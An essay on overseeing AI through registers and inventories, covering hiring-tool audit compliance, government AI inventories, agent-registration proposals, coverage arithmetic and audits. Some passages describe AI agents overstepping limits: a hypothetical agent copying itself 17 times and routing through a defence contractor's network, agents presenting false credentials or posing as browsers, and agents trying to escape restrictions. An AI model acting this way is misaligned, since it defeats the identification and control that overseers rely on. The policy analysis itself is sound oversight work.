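Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The study could not establish whether these numbers reflect mass disobedience, because the law leaves employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other criteria can therefore decide that it has nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law,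 uses an uncovered tool or uses no tool.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If 5% used one, about 20 should have published an audit, and the 18 that did would make the rate about 90%. If half used one, about 195 should have published an audit, and the rate would be about 9%.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used it. The 17 cases can't be used to estimate a citywide rate of non-compliance, because they are only potential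 cases and the department had selected the companies. They do suggest that at least part of the gap in the earlier study was non-compliance.

The evidence on federal inventories mostly concerns a different kind of error, faults in the entries that agencies did list. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 inventories gave complete information about every use. The other 15 had gaps or mistakes, including some entries that were not AI. To find out how many uses the agencies had left off, auditors would have to search the agencies' software independently.

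Inventories that agencies update once a year can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025 the GAO reported that the AI uses listed by 11 selected agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the category that includes language models, rose from 32 to 282. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting rather than new use. If most of it was new use, an agency that relied on its 2023 list in late 2024 would have missed most of its generative AI uses.

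In the UK, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory for central departments. The committee took this as a sign of slow progress, which seems right given the size of the government. But readers can't tell from the published list whether a department with no records ignored the requirement, is still preparing its records, or has only tools that the standard doesn't cover.

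## Whether uncounted model calls defeat such schemes

The gaps in official lists suggest a general argument against overseeing AI with registers:

1. The scheme works only if it can list every system it has to oversee.
2. Those systems are numerous, widely scattered and constantly changing.
3. A substantial share of them is missing from the list.
4. The missing systems carry risks that matter.
5. Therefore the scheme cannot do what it promises.

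The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. But some schemes work without a complete list, and nobody has measured what share is missing.

### Recalls need every entry, but refusals don't

Suppose an update makes a model overlook reports of gas leaks, so the email program stops marking them URGENT. A regulator who wants every affected shop to change models has to reach all thousand of them. If the register lists 900, the other 100 keep missing the warnings, and the regulator can't tell from the register which shops they are. Anyone estimating total exposure has the same difficulty, such as when calculating how many businesses would lose their customer service if one model provider failed.

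The provider could help with a recall by withdrawing the faulty model or writing to every customer with an API key. It could do either without a list of programs, but these steps wouldn't reach organizations that run a downloaded copy of the model.

Tracing one agent is much less demanding, because an investigator needs only the entry for its identifier. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identification, which means linking an AI's action to a responsible human. They propose a public registry of owners' identities and the public keys for checking digital signatures. An agent would sign its request, and the recipient would check the signature against the registry. An unregistered agent would fail the check, so the recipient could refuse the request without knowing about the agent beforehand.

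Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends registration on similar grounds. She would require anyone who deals with an agent to verify its registration, much as employers have to check that a new employee is allowed to work. If an agent broke the rules, the authorities could revoke its registration, and nobody could then legally do business with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch", although the agent's program might still be running. Revocation would not affect an email program that only writes summaries, because that program doesn't do business with anyone.

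The AI AGENT Act, a US bill that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in July, takes the same approach to consumer agents. According to the office's summary of a draft, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission could act for people on large online platforms, and a platform could turn away the rest. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill as consumer protection for e-commerce, and the number of agents elsewhere doesn't matter for that purpose. The first premise is therefore true of recalls and totals but false of schemes that trace or refuse individual agents.

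### A large population with no obvious unit

The number of programs that call a model is growing. GitHub's count of repositories with a model SDK nearly tripled in a year. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July report from the internet company Cloudflare that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. Cloudflare's figure measures traffic, so some of the rise may come from the same agents sending more requests.

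The number of agents alone doesn't make registration impossible. Browsers check websites' security certificates billions of times a day, and Arbel and colleagues propose to build their registry on the same principles. Software could register each agent automatically as the agent starts.

Deciding what to register is harder. Arbel and colleagues tell a story in which a user asks Claude to improve a home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other models, and one of the agents approves a route through a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive three months later, some agents no longer exist. As with sub-agents, the number of agents involved depends on how "agent" is defined.

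Arbel and colleagues propose registering a new kind of company, an "A-corp", owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. An agent would need the A-corp's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend its money. The registry would hold one entry per A-corp, however many copies the agents made. They also predict that agents in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents that have the same goals, so over time each company would behave like a single agent. Nobody has tested this prediction, but the link to a human owner doesn't depend on it.

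Hadfield and colleagues prefer to follow the agents themselves. They say an ID system should record how agents descend from one another as people or programs copy and merge them, and should work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that exists for 20 years. This would preserve more detail than a register of owners but require far more entries. An owner-based register avoids most of the difficulty in the second premise, but a regulator couldn't use it to find out how many agents are running.

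### How much is missing

No study has taken a random sample of programs that call a model and checked how many appear in a register, so there is no rate to support the third premise. The figures for Android apps and New York employers cover manifests and published audits, so they do not provide this rate. Most registers plausibly omit a substantial share of these programs, but the evidence does not rule out either 10% or 90%.

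How well a future register would work depends partly on whether agents identify themselves. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 of 30 well-known agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published the stable names and address ranges that a website needs to recognise their requests. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from. An agent may identify itself without documenting the practice, and the 30 products are not a random sample. But they come under more public scrutiny than most, so obscure products probably don't do much better.

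Operators also have a reason to hide their agents, because an agent that identifies itself can lose access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested what popular websites and a sample of lesser-known ones serve to software that declares itself an AI agent. About one site in five refused the agent. Most of these refusals appeared in no published policy, and they disappeared when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser.

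The AI AGENT Act would change this incentive by requiring large platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms. The owner of a shopping agent would then have a good reason to register it, but the owner of the email program would not, because that program doesn't need access to any platform.

### Whether the missing calls matter

Many uncounted model calls are surely trivial, and some figures suggest that even agents rarely do anything drastic. Cosmic, a software company, summarises research by Anthropic in which only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. In the same research, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. About half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake, so the figures may not apply to finance or medicine. If a service's agents take a million actions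 a day, 0.8% is still 8,000 irreversible actions.

Anthropic's 73% is compatible with the finding by Weng and colleagues that people never see 71% of the outputs in popular open-source agents, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counts tool calls in use, whereas Weng and colleagues count each kind of output once, however often the program produces it. A person can also supervise an agent without reading every reply that it acts on.

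Weng and colleagues also examined how well these programs check a model's replies before acting on them. For each call site, one AI agent worked out which constraints the task required, without seeing the code, and another extracted the constraints in the code. A typical constraint is that the program should run only tools it had offered to the model. The code failed to meet 63% of the required constraints, and only 5.3% of call sites met all of them. CodeWhale, a coding agent, runs Python code from a model's reply without asking for approval or isolating it from the rest of the machine, although its documentation calls the feature "sandboxed".

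Most of the roughly 1,700 gaps seem to have had no serious consequence, but in 114 of them the missing constraint lay on a path from a bad reply to a harmful effect. The researchers grouped these 114 into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of the mechanisms in tests, which shows that ordinary-looking code around a model call can be dangerous.

All 40 of these programs are popular and public, so the results don't show that unlisted programs are worse. An unlisted program might be safer than average if nobody thought its summaries of customer emails were worth reporting, or more dangerous if its owner kept it off the list to avoid scrutiny. The fourth premise is probably true of some unlisted programs, but the size of the risk is unknown.

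### The range that a partial register leaves open

A simple calculation shows how much this ignorance matters. Let *c* be the share of systems that a register covers, *r* the share of listed systems that cause harm in a year, and *u* the same share among unlisted systems. The share of all systems that cause harm is

*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

The register contains no information about *u*, the share of unregistered systems that cause harm, so *u* could be anything from 0 to 1. If the register covers a share *c* of all systems, and a share *r* of those cause harm, the overall rate lies between *c* × *r* and *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*). For example, if the register covers 60% of systems and 1% of those cause harm, the range is 0.6% to 40.6%.

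The width of the range is always 1 − *c*, or 40 percentage points here. Studying the listed systems more closely would give a better value for *r* but would leave the range just as wide. The upper end is absurd, since it requires every unlisted system to cause harm. But ruling it out takes an assumption or some evidence from outside the register:

| What one adds about unlisted systems | Overall rate |
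|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% to 40.6% |
| They cause harm at most five times as often as listed ones | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| They cause harm no more often than listed ones | 0.6% to 1% |
| They cause harm exactly as often as listed ones | 1% |
| A random sample of 300 includes none that caused harm | 0.6% to about 1%, at 95% confidence |

Assuming equal rates is convenient but hard to defend, because the reasons a system goes unlisted may also affect how dangerous it is. A limit of five times is easier to believe, though the number five is a guess. Only the random sample relies on new data, and drawing it would require a way to find unlisted systems.

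The calculation also assumes that *c* is known. If we know only that the register covers between 40% and 80% of systems, the range with no other assumptions widens to between 0.4% and 60.4%.

The result also depends on the unit. To estimate harm per model call, *c* must be the share of calls that come from listed systems, and *r* the rate of harm per call. Suppose the register lists 60% of systems, including all the largest products, and these make 99% of the calls. With *r* still at 1%, the range is 0.99% to 1.99%. If the listed 60% make just 10% of the calls, the range is 0.1% to 90.1%. A register of the largest products can therefore help estimate the harm from an average call, even if it would rarely reveal a dangerous program that few people run.

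### Checking agents where they act

A regulator who can't find every agent can still require identification when an agent does something consequential. Hadfield and colleagues describe a system that came out of a workshop. An agent's owner would register it with a third party and receive an identifier that, like a licence plate, only the registry could trace to the owner. A shop selling socks could ignore the identifier, while a bank could ask which model the agent uses and what its owner has authorised it to do. Opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials would require stricter checks.

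Hadfield and colleagues think this could start with voluntary standards. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) also relies on incentives and proposes three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, the next gives its owner legal protections in return for more information, and the highest requires a bond that can pay for damage. He expects the registry to support an insurance market, which would encourage more owners to register without a government mandate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would also tie each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority.

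Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle could not have checked its registration beforehand. Some agents will present false credentials to people who can't tell the difference. Buyers of illegal goods may want anonymity as much as sellers do. And a business may prefer not to check, because checking costs money and could drive customers away. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents that act in public to register and businesses to verify their registration. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurance could compensate the pedestrian if the vehicle's owner had bought it, but the owners most likely to cause harm may be the least likely to buy it voluntarily.

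*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper on agent identity, makes the more basic objection that current proposals depend on someone willing to issue or vouch for an identity. They fail in the cases where identification would be most useful: open-source models that have no provider, AI companies that cooperate only in part, providers that profit from hiding an agent's origin, and operators beyond a regulator's reach.

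A service can partly overcome this by refusing every agent that lacks a valid identity, since a refusal doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But the service first has to know it is dealing with an agent. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* recommends cryptographic proof of identity because websites' blocklists fail as soon as a program changes its name. Such proof would stop one agent from impersonating another, but it wouldn't expose an agent disguised as a person using a browser unless people had to prove who they are too.

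Desai (2026) doubts that rules for human agents are the right starting point, and argues that ordinary software engineering already deals with several of the concerns, particularly through the client-server design, in which one program sends requests and another decides which to carry out. A payment service built this way could cap refunds at £50 for every program that contacts it, including the email program, whether or not the service knew that a language model had written the request. Limits like this don't require anyone to identify agents, but they work only for harms that a fixed rule can describe. For example, a scam made up of many small, valid-looking payments could stay under the cap.

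### Registering models instead of agents

There are far fewer advanced models than programs that call them, so a list of models is easier to complete. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a register of advanced models in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used to train a model, how they had tested it and what risks they knew about. Business customers would have to check that the model was registered, possibly every time they called it. Suspending a model's registration could stop thousands of programs at once, including programs missing from any register of agents.

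Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply when a business downloads an open-weight model for internal use. That gap matters more now that open-weight models handle most of OpenRouter's tokens. No provider could cut off such a model, and inspectors might learn of it only by visiting the business.

Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on how people use their models, how often people misuse them and how often agents try to escape their restrictions. Companies already have most of these data, so the cost should be modest. For hosted models, the cards could give a rate of misuse per request without anyone listing the programs that call them. The cards would not cover local models, and a provider might not be able to tell that a customer was using a model's replies to reject benefit claims.

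### Duties and audits that do not start from a list

Legal duties can apply to unregistered programs. Under a liability rule, the shop would have to pay for damage its email program caused even if the program wasn't on any list. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, courts traditionally look for a clear causal link between human intent and the result, while agents can do things nobody programmed or expected. This overstates the problem somewhat, because people can be liable for carelessness without intending harm. But the victim still has to find out that a program caused the harm and who ran it, which is the problem registration was supposed to solve.

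In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. The law could consider an operator's use of identifiers and other visibility measures when deciding liability, instead of requiring services to refuse unidentified agents. This would give operators a reason to adopt the measures before anything went wrong, though the incentive would be weak for those who expected never to be caught.

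A duty could also begin when a program uses a model's replies in a certain way. For example, the law could require a check in ordinary code before any reply triggers a payment. Some evidence suggests that such checks work. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 mechanisms, and adding the missing constraint for each one stopped all 38 attacks. The duty would apply to every program that makes payments, but a regulator would still have to find the programs that ignored it.

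Random audits are one way to look for uncounted model calls. A government has no list of agents, but it usually has a list of businesses and can audit a random sample of them. If 10% of businesses in an industry run a program that breaks the rules, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such business. With a sample of 400, inspectors could estimate the share to within about three percentage points, provided they could recognise every such program. They would also learn about unlisted systems, and that information is needed to narrow the range in the table above.

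Audits are much worse at finding rare dangers. If one business in 10,000 runs a dangerous agent, a sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of including one. Inspectors would also need legal access to private code and network logs, and would miss agents that people run at home or abroad. An audit can estimate how common a problem is, but a recall would still need a complete list.

### Privacy and cost

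Any scheme that tracks agents also tracks the people who use them. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents is close to information about the person. A few cloud companies dominate the market for computing power, so asking them to look for agents would mean asking them to monitor much of society. Chan and colleagues add in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked IDs to pick out valuable targets.

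*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an agent should normally be allowed to do whatever its user may do, and that it should say whom it acts for. These principles conflict when the user may browse anonymously, for example on a medical website. An identifier that only a registry can trace would help, as long as the registry is secure and releases names only when the law requires it.

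Limiting a scheme's scope would help more. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing businesses over private individuals, and risky services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Such limits would leave many agents unidentified, but a scheme that controls access to pathogens doesn't need to identify shopping agents.

Checking an identifier adds little delay. Arbel and colleagues expect a check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, so an agent that had to identify itself 80 times during a task would lose 8 to 24 seconds. Reviewing the agents would take much more work. Under the draft AI AGENT Act, the FTC would have 180 days to evaluate each registered agent. If 10,000 products applied in a year, it would have to finish about 27 a day, including weekends. The draft allows independent bodies to certify agents, which would spread the work, but somebody would have to supervise the certifiers.

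Supporters of registration disagree about the burden on people who don't use agents. Arbel and colleagues say their system adds no identification requirements for people acting for themselves. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people may have to prove they are not AI agents, and consider economy-wide identity checks too onerous and too hard to enforce. This worry seems justified wherever agents can pass for people, because a service that doesn't ask people for proof will also admit any agent that claims to be human.
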